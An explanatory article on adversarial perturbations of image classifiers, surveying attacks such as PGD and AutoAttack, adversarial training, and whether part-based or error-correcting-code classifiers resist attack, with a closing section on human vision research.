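# Hierarchical and part-based image classification as a defence against adversarial perturbation

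## Adversarial perturbations and the earlier history of part-based recognition

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a classifier give the wrong label. In images the change is often too faint for a person to notice, but it can make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Researchers first reported the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and no defence has yet removed it. One proposed defence is to replace the ordinary, or flat, classifier, which maps pixels directly to a label, with a part-based one. A part-based classifier first detects features that a person could name, such as a bird's head, torso and wings or the red colour and eight sides of a stop sign, and derives the label from those. The proposal combines the study of attacks on neural networks, which is little more than a decade old, with the recognition of objects by their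 parts, which developed separately and goes back to the 1970s.

### How an attacker finds a perturbation

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard test set of pictures in ten classes such as cat, truck and ship, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. A neural network passes these numbers through many layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions to produce one score per label, and it picks the label with the highest score. The scores can also be converted into probabilities. The usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct label. It is close to zero when that probability is close to one, and it grows as the probability shrinks.

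Training adjusts the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights shows which way to nudge each weight to make the loss smaller, and training consists of a great many such nudges. An attacker can run the same calculation with the roles swapped, holding the weights still and taking the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result shows, for each of the 3,072 numbers, whether raising or lowering it makes the loss larger. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by the full permitted amount ε in the harmful direction:

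x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. Each pixel changes only slightly, but thousands of these changes push the scores in the same direction, and their effects add up.

An attacker with no limits could replace the picture with another one, so a claim of robustness is meaningless without a perturbation budget. The most common budget, written ℓ∞, caps the change to each colour value but lets the attacker change every value in the image at once. Image files usually store these values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, could become any value from 112 to 128, a change of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction.

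The ℓ2 budget caps the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Benchmarks on CIFAR-10 often set it at 0.5, on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1. That allows a change of a little over two steps out of 255 if it is spread evenly over every value, or half the range if it is concentrated on one. In a patch attack, the attacker may instead change only one small region, but by any amount, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, and people can easily see the patch.

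A single step along the gradient is a crude attack because the gradient changes as the image changes. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a multi-step version the standard. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts at a random point within the budget, then repeatedly takes a small step and projects the result back into the permitted set. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, found that the final losses clustered tightly, and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

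### Weak tests and strong ones

That conjecture assumes that the gradients are informative, but a defence can make them uninformative without making the classifier harder to fool. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference of that year. Seven depended on gradient masking, meaning they looked strong only because their gradients were useless to the attacker. Some contained a step with no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially.

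The attacks were fairly simple to repair. When a step has no usable derivative, the attacker runs it normally but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. When a defence is random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs of masking: a one-step attack beats a multi-step one, a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, or an attack with no limit on perturbation size still fails on some images.

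Many part-based classifiers include a step that picks the most likely part or applies a yes-or-no rule. The gradient of such a step is zero almost everywhere, so standard PGD will stall on it regardless of how robust the classifier is. A fair test therefore needs an adaptive attack, which is designed with full knowledge of the defence.

Masking can also arise by accident. If a designer multiplies all of a network's scores by a large constant, every label stays the same, but the probability of the correct label rounds to one, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack partly to avoid such failures. It runs four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size, and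 one of these uses a loss that does not change when the scores are rescaled. FAB searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and Square Attack uses only the network's outputs on up to 5,000 trial images, without gradients. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two of more than 50 published classifiers, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them.

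Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that it remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public leaderboard. RobustBench's maintainers treat adaptive attacks as a complement to AutoAttack. If a classifier with an unusual structure scores well on AutoAttack, that is a reason to test it further.

Attacks can only put an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified robustness gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within a stated budget changes the label of a given image. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its usual form in 2019. The classifier labels many copies of the image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and returns the majority label. A small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies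 only slightly, so it can change only a limited share of the votes. If the winning label's share p is above one half, no perturbation with ℓ2 norm below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can change the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the safe radius is about 0.58. Because p is estimated from samples, the guarantee has a small, stated chance of error. The noise also lowers accuracy, and in 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with the best uncertified ones on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

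### Adversarial training and its price

The best uncertified defence was, and is, adversarial training: training on images perturbed to fool the model as it stands at each step. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a single problem with two nested parts:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, and the defender solves the outer minimum by finding weights θ that keep the average loss low under that attack. The training program runs PGD on each batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed versions. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 46% in 2017. Athalye and colleagues attacked the same defence a year later and found no sign of masking. They measured 47%, while most rival defences fell below 10%.

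The price is clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images that the model labels correctly. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts. Natural error is the share of images that the model mislabels with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it labels correctly but that lie within ε of a decision boundary, where an attacker can tip them over. Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

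min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ]

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The right-hand term, which needs no label, penalises any difference between the network's output f(x) on the clean image and its output on the worst nearby image x′. The balance between the two terms is set by 1/λ. When Zhang and colleagues raised 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%, while robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 26.5% to 50.6%.

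They also gave a toy example in which no classifier could be both accurate and robust. A line is divided into stripes of width ε, with labels that alternate from one stripe to the next. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean points, but every point lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can move points that far can make it misclassify all of them. An attacker cannot do any further damage to a classifier that always gives the same answer, but that classifier is already wrong half the time. Photographs are not obviously like this, since a change too small to see does not make a person mistake a cat for a truck. The example therefore proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that it is unavoidable for images.

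The trade-off has persisted in practice. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models on the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, the top robust model has a robust accuracy of 75.28% under AutoAttack at 8/255 and a clean accuracy of 93.6%, compared with a clean accuracy of 99.5% for the best ordinary model. On ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual budget is only 4/255. The top robust model there has a robust accuracy of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%, compared with a clean accuracy of 91.0% for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap in clean accuracy comes from differences in network design. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet.

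These figures are the baseline for any part-based defence. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so somebody may have done better without submitting the result, but more recent work doesn't suggest a large improvement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (November 2026) chose four strong ImageNet models, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

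### Features that predict the label and break easily

The part-based proposal relies on the explanation of why networks are so easy to fool given by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on average, so that E[y · f(x)] is at least some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation, so that E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] is still positive. A useful but non-robust feature helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training does not favour robust features over non-robust ones, so a faint texture that correlates with cats can reduce the loss as much as a pair of ears.

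To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until an ordinary network gave it a different label, then relabelled the image to match. Every image now looked mislabelled to a person, such as a clear picture of a dog labelled "cat". They trained a fresh network only on these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. It scored 63.3% when they had chosen the wrong labels at random, and 43.7% when every class had its own fixed wrong label, which made the visible content consistently misleading. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gives 95.3%. The network could only have learned about real cats from the perturbations, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that real cats share.

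They also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to keep only the features that an adversarially trained model uses. Ordinary training on the rebuilt set produced a fairly robust network. They concluded that models will become both robust and interpretable only if people build human priors into training. A list of named parts is one such prior.

The main reply was Nakkiran's (2019) *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, part of a discussion published in the online journal Distill. Nakkiran altered PGD so that each step fooled the target network while keeping ten other networks correct. The resulting perturbations fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, against 52.1% for standard PGD. A network trained on the relabelled perturbed images scored only 2.5% on the normal test set. So some perturbations exploit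 quirks of one trained network and carry no information about the classes.

A second demonstration in the same reply uses no brittle features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple rule solves the task and withstands very large perturbations, but a network trained until it had fitted even the wrong labels failed under a tiny one. Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had never claimed brittle features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that the existence of such features is enough for the problem to persist after every bug is fixed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) later challenged the use of the word "useful", arguing that a feature should count as useful only if it helps under several different ways of training.

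The dispute matters for part-based defences. If fragility comes mainly from brittle patterns in the data, then choosing the features by hand addresses the cause. If it comes from the way networks fit their training data, a wing detector will be fragile too. Even on the account of Ilyas and colleagues, a detector for a feature named "wing" could still find wings by some faint texture that goes with them.

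### Why alignment researchers care

Some researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, regard adversarial perturbation as a small version of their own problem. Stanislav Fort argued in 2024 that people cannot write down how they recognise a tortoise, so they teach a machine with examples, and its judgments then agree with theirs almost everywhere. The exceptions are so rare that random testing misses them, but a deliberate search finds one next to nearly every image. In his view, human values are just as hard to write down, and a powerful system that searches for high-scoring actions might find the exceptions by itself. Fort thinks vision should be solved first because it has clear benchmarks and fast experiments. The analogy is imperfect, because image attacks have an agreed limit on how much the image can change and an agreed right answer, and nobody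 has agreed on an equivalent of either for the actions of a powerful AI system. Robust models may also agree with people less than Fort hopes. Reznik and colleagues generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Seventeen other robust models matched an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, while people matched one another 81.3% of the time.

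### Parts before deep learning

Building human categories into the machine was once the normal way to do computer vision. In 1973 Martin Fischler and Robert Elschlager described a face as a few small templates, for the eyes, nose and mouth, joined by imaginary springs. Their program looked for the placement with the lowest total cost, counting both how badly each template matched the pixels under it and how far the springs had to stretch. (Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory later made a related claim about human vision.)

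From the 1990s, Pietro Perona and colleagues developed the same idea into a probability model called the constellation model. A detector proposes candidate points in the image, and the model assigns a probability to their appearance and relative positions, allowing for parts that are hidden or missing. It then compares the probability that the points come from the object with the probability that they are background clutter. By 2003, a version could learn parts from images without part labels, and it classified motorbikes, faces, aeroplanes and spotted cats with more than 90% accuracy. Its weakness was the amount of computation it needed, since matching six parts to thirty candidate points gives 30⁶ combinations, about 730 million.

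Deformable part models, which Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues introduced in 2008, were faster and became the leading method for finding objects in photographs. Each model had a coarse template for the whole object and several finer ones for its parts. The score for a location was the match of the coarse template plus, for each part, the best nearby match minus a penalty for distance from the part's expected position. The models learned the part positions from training images in which only whole objects were boxed.

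End-to-end networks displaced these systems soon after 2012, when a deep convolutional network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin. The part models had relied on a handful of parts in a fixed layout and on hand-designed descriptions of edges and image gradients, which more data could not improve. A deep network learned every layer from the labels and kept getting better with more images and faster processors. It could use any pattern that predicted the label, including patterns no engineer would have thought of. Ilyas and colleagues argue that this freedom also allows networks to learn brittle features. The older systems do not prove that parts give protection, though, because their designers worried about clutter, hidden parts and changes of viewpoint, and gave little thought to an opponent who could compute the model's gradients.

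The proposal is to bring back named parts while keeping neural networks. A network learns to detect features that people use and can label, and a rule or a small second model derives the final label from them. Supporters hope that a small perturbation will disrupt features such as "octagonal" or "has wings" less than the unnamed patterns on which a flat classifier relies. They also hope that making a stop sign pass for a speed-limit sign will require an attacker to change its colour, shape and lettering together, because any feature left unchanged would contradict the others and reveal the attack. Both hopes depend on the detectors, which are themselves networks with the same pixels as input. A single perturbation may cause errors in several detectors at once, and the protection this design can guarantee depends on how the final step combines those errors.

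## What splitting a label into features would guarantee

Eykholt and Prakash (2018), in *Designing Adversarially Resilient Classifiers using Resilient Feature Engineering*, set out the most explicit version of the part-based proposal. The designer picks a feature that helps predict the label and builds an extractor for it, a program that takes an image and returns a value such as "red" or "octagon". The designer keeps adding features until new ones stop ruling out labels, then writes a last step that maps the extracted values to the labels they allow. They argue that if no small perturbation can fool any of the extractors, none can fool the whole classifier, but they ran no experiments.

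### Nine road signs

The example uses nine US road signs: Stop, Yield, Do Not Enter, Left Turn Ahead, Right Turn Ahead, No Pedestrians, Speed Limit 25, Speed Limit 45 and Hospital. One extractor returns the sign's main colour and another its shape. The output is a row of nine digits, each zero or one, with a one for every label still possible. Red leaves Stop, Yield and Do Not Enter, and adding "octagon" leaves only Stop. A square could be No Pedestrians or Hospital, but a blue square can only be Hospital.

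Left Turn Ahead and Right Turn Ahead are both yellow diamonds, so the output contains two ones and the method cannot choose between them. Eykholt and Prakash mention only this pair, but the 25 and 45 speed-limit signs have the same problem, since both are white rectangles. Telling them apart would require an extractor that reads numbers, and an attacker could target that extractor just as easily as an ordinary sign classifier.

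For such cases they suggest using the features as a filter. An ordinary classifier produces a probability for each label, and the system multiplies these by the row of zeros and ones and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an attacker perturbs a Stop sign so that the ordinary classifier gives 0.7 to Left Turn Ahead, 0.2 to Speed Limit 45 and 0.1 to Stop. If the extractors still return "red" and "octagon", the filter removes the two wrong labels and Stop rises to 1. But if the attacker perturbs a Left Turn Ahead sign until the classifier gives 0.7 to Right Turn Ahead, the filter keeps both labels and the attack succeeds. As long as the extractors return the right features, the attacker can only make the system confuse a sign with others that share all its features.

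The filter also creates a new way to fail, because an attacker who fools only the colour extractor can make it delete the right label even when the ordinary classifier had chosen that label. A follow-up paper, *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), proposed flagging an image for a person to check whenever the features and the ordinary classifier disagree, which replaces some wrong labels with refusals to answer.

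Eykholt and Prakash recommend choosing features that strongly predict the label, on the theory that attacks exploit features only weakly connected to it. A year later, Ilyas and colleagues showed that brittle patterns can also predict well, so a designer has to check separately that a feature is hard to change.

### The composition theorems

Eykholt and Prakash state two theorems. According to the serial composition theorem, if an extractor F resists every perturbation up to some size, so does G(F(x)), where G is a function of the extractor's output. The parallel composition theorem extends this to several extractors that feed one function, G(F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x)).

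If "resists" means that the output stays constant, the proof takes one line. Suppose Fᵢ(x + δ) = Fᵢ(x) for every extractor i and every perturbation δ within the budget ε. Then

G(F₁(x + δ), …, Fₙ(x + δ)) = G(F₁(x), …, Fₙ(x))

because G receives the same values in both cases. G can be a decision tree, a lookup table or another neural network. If the extractors tolerate different budgets, the smallest one applies to the whole. Proofs carry over as well, so a designer with certified robustness for every extractor on some image would also have it for the label. The label may still be wrong, of course. An extractor that returns "blue" for a Stop sign under every permitted perturbation is perfectly constant.

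Eykholt and Prakash define an adversarial input differently, as one that the classifier gets wrong even though it gets a nearby input with the same true label right. They call a classifier resilient if it has no such inputs. A classifier that answers "Stop" to everything is therefore resilient, because wherever it is wrong, it is also wrong about every neighbour with the same true label. An extractor that mistakes an octagon for a triangle and, after a small perturbation, for a diamond can also be resilient, as long as it gets no nearby version of the octagon right.

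That extractor breaks the serial theorem as stated. Suppose the last step maps octagons and triangles to "give way" and diamonds to "warning". The extractor classifies the original Stop sign as a triangle, which gets the correct label by luck, and the perturbed one as a diamond, which gets the wrong label. The complete classifier therefore has an adversarial input, although the extractor counts as resilient. The proofs in the paper's appendix avoid such cases by assuming that the last step makes no mistakes and that each label matches exactly one combination of features, so that only correct features can produce a correct label. Accurate extractors would also solve the problem, because they would not make lucky errors.

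The 2019 follow-up switched to the constant-output definition and proved both theorems in a few lines. It claims robustness only for a chosen set of inputs. Some such restriction is unavoidable, because an extractor that can return both "red" and "blue" must change its output somewhere, and the output cannot be constant around images near that change.

### When some extractors fail

The theorems cover only images on which every extractor withstands the attack. When one fails, the outcome depends on how the last step treats a wrong feature. Suppose a classifier uses seven features and an attack makes each one wrong on 5% of images, independently of the others. A rule that requires all seven to be correct fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. Each extra feature makes such a rule easier to attack, because the attacker only has to break the weakest one. Trees of classifiers have a similar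 limit.

A more tolerant rule picks the label whose description fits best. If any two labels differ in at least three features, one wrong feature still leaves the correct label as the closest match, and the rule fails only when two or more features are wrong:

1 − 0.95⁷ − 7 · 0.05 · 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.044

This is much better than 30%, but only slightly better than the 5% failure rate of a single extractor. A rule that tolerated two wrong features would fail 0.4% of the time, but it would require any two labels to differ in at least five features. With seven yes-or-no features, at most 16 labels can differ from one another in at least three features, and only two labels can differ in at least five. The road signs meet neither requirement, since Stop and Yield are both red and one wrong shape can turn one into the other.

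These figures all assume that the features fail independently. If the features all fail on the same 5% of images, perhaps the dark or blurred ones, then both the strict and tolerant rules fail on those 5%. If each feature still fails on 5% of images but the failures are spread in the worst way for each rule, the strict rule fails on 35% of images and the tolerant one on 17.5%.

The assumption that features fail independently is hard to defend when an attacker chooses the perturbation. Noise on a telephone line flips bits without regard to the message, so engineers can work out how often two flips will coincide. An attacker takes all the extractors into account and searches for a single perturbation that breaks several features at once. If a random perturbation had a 4.4% chance of breaking two features at once, an attacker who tried 100 unrelated ones would succeed about 99% of the time,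 and following the gradient works far better than guessing. The 5% figure would have to be measured by attacking the whole system, so a designer who has only tested each extractor separately does not know it.

Attacking several features at once is harder than attacking one, because a single perturbation has to move all of them. Suppose the perturbation has an ℓ2 budget and the features respond to unrelated pixel patterns, roughly in proportion to the change. An attacker who splits the budget evenly between two features can move each about 71% (1/√2) as far as if attacking it alone. With four features, the attacker can still move each one half as far. So even features with nothing in common offer modest protection, and features that share pixel patterns offer less.

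### Error-correcting codes as a test

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) tested the independence premise directly. It gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes a codeword of 16, 32 or 64 bits and trained networks to output the bits. Each bit divides the classes into two groups, so one bit might separate cats, ships and frogs from the other seven classes. In the 16-bit code, any two codewords differ in eight places, so the right codeword is still the closest with up to three wrong bits. In practice, each output is a number between −1 and 1, and the system picks the class whose codeword correlates best with the outputs.

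Verma and Swami knew that the bits might fail together, so they spread them over four networks with no shared weights. They expected the networks' errors to differ because each bit poses a different classification problem. Under PGD, a single network with a 16-bit code was 9.9% accurate, while four separate networks were 51.5% accurate. The 32-bit version reached 57.4% without adversarial training, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues. In a footnote, Verma and Swami conceded that coding theory assumes random noise and that adversarial perturbations are not random, but they thought the results justified the analogy.

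Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) overturned these results in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. The original evaluation showed nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1. That budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square, so the result suggested gradient masking. They found that the code passed the networks' outputs through a sigmoid (a function that squeezes any number into a fixed range), a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm, which ruined the gradients. Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm and using a different loss brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. When they then targeted each of the nine wrong labels in turn, with five random starts each, accuracy fell below 5%. In the same paper they broke two other defences that combine several networks, and the accuracy of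 one dropped from 48.4% to zero at a budget of only 0.01.

The scheme was still vulnerable even when every bit had its own network. Zhang, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes*, attacked that version by pushing each output towards the matching bit of a chosen wrong class. They could often flip one bit and leave the others almost unchanged, so the bits were fairly independent in that sense, but the attack then flipped more of them, one after another. It produced the chosen wrong label for 98.6% of CIFAR-10 images and 93.3% of German traffic signs. They searched for small perturbations instead of setting a fixed limit on their size, and the typical change to a colour value was about 3 steps out of 255.

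The results are slightly better under careful testing at a fixed perturbation budget. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, varied how much of the network the 16 bits shared and tested each version against several adaptive attacks. The robust accuracies below are the lowest they found on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

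| How the 16 bits are produced | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of four bits share most layers | 88.5% | 1.4% |
| Pairs of bits share most layers | 87.5% | 7.1% |
| Every bit has its own network | 85.8% | 26.4% |
| Own network, with adversarial training for each bit | 80.7% | 41.6% |

An attacker has to flip at least four bits to defeat this code. When the bits shared layers, the attacks most often flipped eight, the full distance between two codewords. With separate networks, they usually flipped closer to four. Separation helps, since the accuracy of ordinary ensembles of 6 or 16 networks fell to about zero under the same attacks. But it doesn't help enough, because longer codes brought no improvement, and even with adversarial training the best trade-off in the table is below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for plain adversarial training in 2018.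 The networks were small, so the comparison is rough. Researchers still propose such codes, for example in *Contrastive ECOC* (2025), which learns the codewords.

The bits, however, are arbitrary groupings of classes. Cats, ships and frogs share no visible feature that defines them as a group, so a detector for that group may be harder to protect than a detector for "octagonal". The experiments are therefore evidence about combining fallible detectors, but much weaker evidence about detectors for features that people can name.

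### Why detectors in one network fail together

Recent theory offers an explanation for the cost of sharing layers. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, start from the observation that networks store more features than they have dimensions. A layer represents each feature as a direction, and when there are more features than dimensions, some of the directions must overlap. If h is the layer's activity, aᵢ the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length one, then the network reads feature j as

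vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ over i ≠ j of aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ)

The sum is interference from other features. It stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once, but an attacker can activate many of them slightly. If "octagon" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other features, raising each by 0.1 changes the octagon reading by 1.

Stevinson and colleagues checked this in small artificial networks where they controlled the overlap. The perturbations that PGD found matched the ones the geometry predicted, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (random directions score about zero). Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently and 98% of the time when the arrangements converged. Separate extractors trained on similar images may therefore share weaknesses. Stevinson and colleagues present overlap as one sufficient cause of adversarial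 perturbations, alongside other causes.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) makes a related point about compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering many rarely active signals from a few measurements. The theory guarantees recovery with high probability under random conditions, but not against an adversary. Verma and Swami conceded the same limitation in their footnote.

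### Whether features are easier to protect than labels

The composition argument makes the label's robustness depend on the feature extractors, so splitting a label helps only if features are easier to make robust than labels. Eykholt and colleagues stated the intuition that they are in 2019 and tested it on colour, about the simplest feature a sign has. Their extractor locates the sign, classes each pixel as red, blue or yellow by its hue, and takes a weighted vote. They attacked an ordinary sign classifier with a perturbation budget of 8/255 to make it mistake Stop signs for blue or yellow signs. The extractor still returned "red" for more than 93% of the attacks that fooled the classifier.

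Those attacks did not target the extractor, though. When Eykholt and colleagues looked for permitted changes that would alter the extracted colour, it stayed the same on only about 75% of the Stop signs. The failures were mostly poor images, such as very dark ones. Small changes alter the hue of dark pixels more easily. If an attacker can change each value by up to 8 steps, a bright red pixel with red, green and blue values of 200, 30 and 40 stays red, but a dark one with values of 20, 14 and 14 can become 12, 14 and 22, which is blue. They checked only the edges of the permitted range, so the extractor may be stable on even fewer images.

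The same paper gives a more favourable example from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. About 90% of MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 erases most changes of up to 0.3. With rounding but no adversarial training, a network had 74.64% robust accuracy against changes of that size, compared with 0% with neither and 89.72% for an adversarially trained network. This robustness depends on most pixels in the data being nearly black or white, which is not true of photographs.

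Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, explain one sense in which finding robust features is simpler than robust classification. They ask for any function that varies across a set of images but changes little when someone perturbs them, even if it predicts nothing. They build such functions from a graph that links nearby images, and prove that in some settings, if their functions are not robust, no robust feature exists. But a designer who wants to detect octagons needs a function whose output matches people's judgements about octagons. The extractor must then be accurate as well as robust, which makes it a classifier again.

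*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) provides the best theoretical support for feature labels. It studies artificial data in d dimensions that form k clusters around centres at right angles to one another, each at distance √d from the origin. Some clusters belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The paper proves that a two-layer network trained only on the two class labels learns the average of the centres in each class. An attacker can then subtract a little of every positive centre and add a little of every negative one, and these small changes add up in the network's score. A perturbation of size about √(d/k) is enough to change the prediction. If the network learns from cluster labels instead, each neuron matches a single centre, and the classifier withstands perturbations of size about √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. For 100 clusters,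 that is roughly a tenfold improvement.

Li and colleagues found the same tendency in real images. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and trained one network on the two group labels and another on the original ten. The ten-label network was more robust under PGD, even when scored only on the two groups. But they also proved that finer labels do not guarantee this gain, because a network can fit every cluster label perfectly and still be as fragile as the averaging one. The benefit therefore depends on which solution training finds.

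Each data point also belongs to exactly one cluster, just as an animal is either a cat or a dog. Parts are different because a single bird has a head, a torso and wings. The theorem therefore supports training on finer categories more directly than it supports detecting parts.

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) models an image as a set of patches, where a few contain a strong, robust feature, such as a cat's ears, and many others contain a faint, brittle one, such as fur texture. It proves that a two-layer network learns mainly the faint features under ordinary training because there are so many of them, and that adversarial training suppresses these and strengthens the robust ones. If real images resemble this model, a wing extractor would also learn mainly texture under ordinary training, and each extractor would need its own adversarial training.

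## Whether human vision is robust because it works by parts

Papers on part-based classifiers often appeal to human vision, because theory alone does not settle whether a wing detector is harder to fool than a bird detector. The argument is that people recognise objects by their parts and are not fooled by small perturbations, so a machine that works by parts should be hard to fool too. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu et al., 2026), for example, cites psychological theories of parts as the motivation for training a robust classifier with part labels. The argument works only if both claims about people are true and recognising objects by parts is the reason small perturbations do not fool them.

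### Geons and stored views

Irving Biederman's recognition-by-components theory of 1987, the usual reference, holds that the visual system breaks an object into simple volumes called geons, such as cylinders, cones and bricks. Fewer than 36 kinds are supposed to be enough for everyday objects, much as about 44 speech sounds are enough for every English word. How the geons fit together matters as much as which ones are present. For example, adding a curved handle to a cylinder makes a mug if the handle is on the side and a bucket if it goes across the top.

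According to the theory, the visual system finds the boundary between two geons at a concavity, such as the inward fold where a handle joins a cup. People then identify each geon from properties of its edges that persist when the viewpoint changes. A straight edge looks straight from almost any angle, parallel edges stay roughly parallel, and edges that meet at a corner still meet. One description of each object is therefore enough for nearly all viewpoints.

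Biederman's best-known evidence came from erasing parts of line drawings. People could usually still name the object when the gaps fell in the middle of lines and left the corners intact. They mostly failed, even with plenty of time, when Biederman removed a similar amount of line at the corners and concavities so that they could not recover the geons. Later experiments used priming, in which seeing a picture once makes people quicker to name it the next time. The benefit was just as large when the second drawing contained only the lines missing from the first as when it repeated the first, as long as both showed the same geons. The visual part of the benefit disappeared when the second drawing showed different geons of the same object.

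Rival view-based accounts hold that the brain stores several views of each object and compares a new image with the nearest ones. Heinrich Bülthoff and Shimon Edelman taught people to recognise unfamiliar shapes resembling bent paperclips, and found that people did worse as the shapes were rotated away from the learned views. Biederman replied that such shapes all consist of the same geons, so his theory does not predict that people will easily tell them apart from new angles. He left such distinctions, like that between an apple and a pear, to a secondary process. This seriously limits the theory's use for image classification, because ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than a hundred breeds of dog, all with the same parts in the same arrangement.

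The theory also does not explain how to get from a photograph to a set of geons, which is the step an attacker would target. The erasure experiments suggest that recognition by parts has weak points too, since removing the same amount of line can have little effect on recognition or prevent it, depending on where the gaps fall. However, those gaps were plainly visible and changed the image much more than a typical adversarial perturbation does.

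### How easily people are fooled

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often guess how a network labels an adversarial image. This challenged researchers' long-held assumption that people see nothing meaningful in such images. They ran eight experiments, most with about 200 people each. Many of the images were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as, say, a bagel or a pinwheel, and in most experiments people had to guess the network's label. When they chose between that label and a random one, they picked the network's 74% of the time. When there were 48 labels to choose from, 88% of participants did better than chance.

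The second figure is less impressive than it sounds. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, pointed out that guessing would produce one match in 48 trials, so anyone with two matches counted as agreeing with the machine. On average, people chose the machine's label for about 10% of images, against 2% by chance. They then repeated the test on ten images, offering four labels that all fitted the image's obvious features. A bright orange curve that the network had labelled "volcano", for example, came with the options volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp. Agreement was 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected by chance. When the other labels were random, it was 49.8%. People had apparently been making educated guesses from colour and outline.

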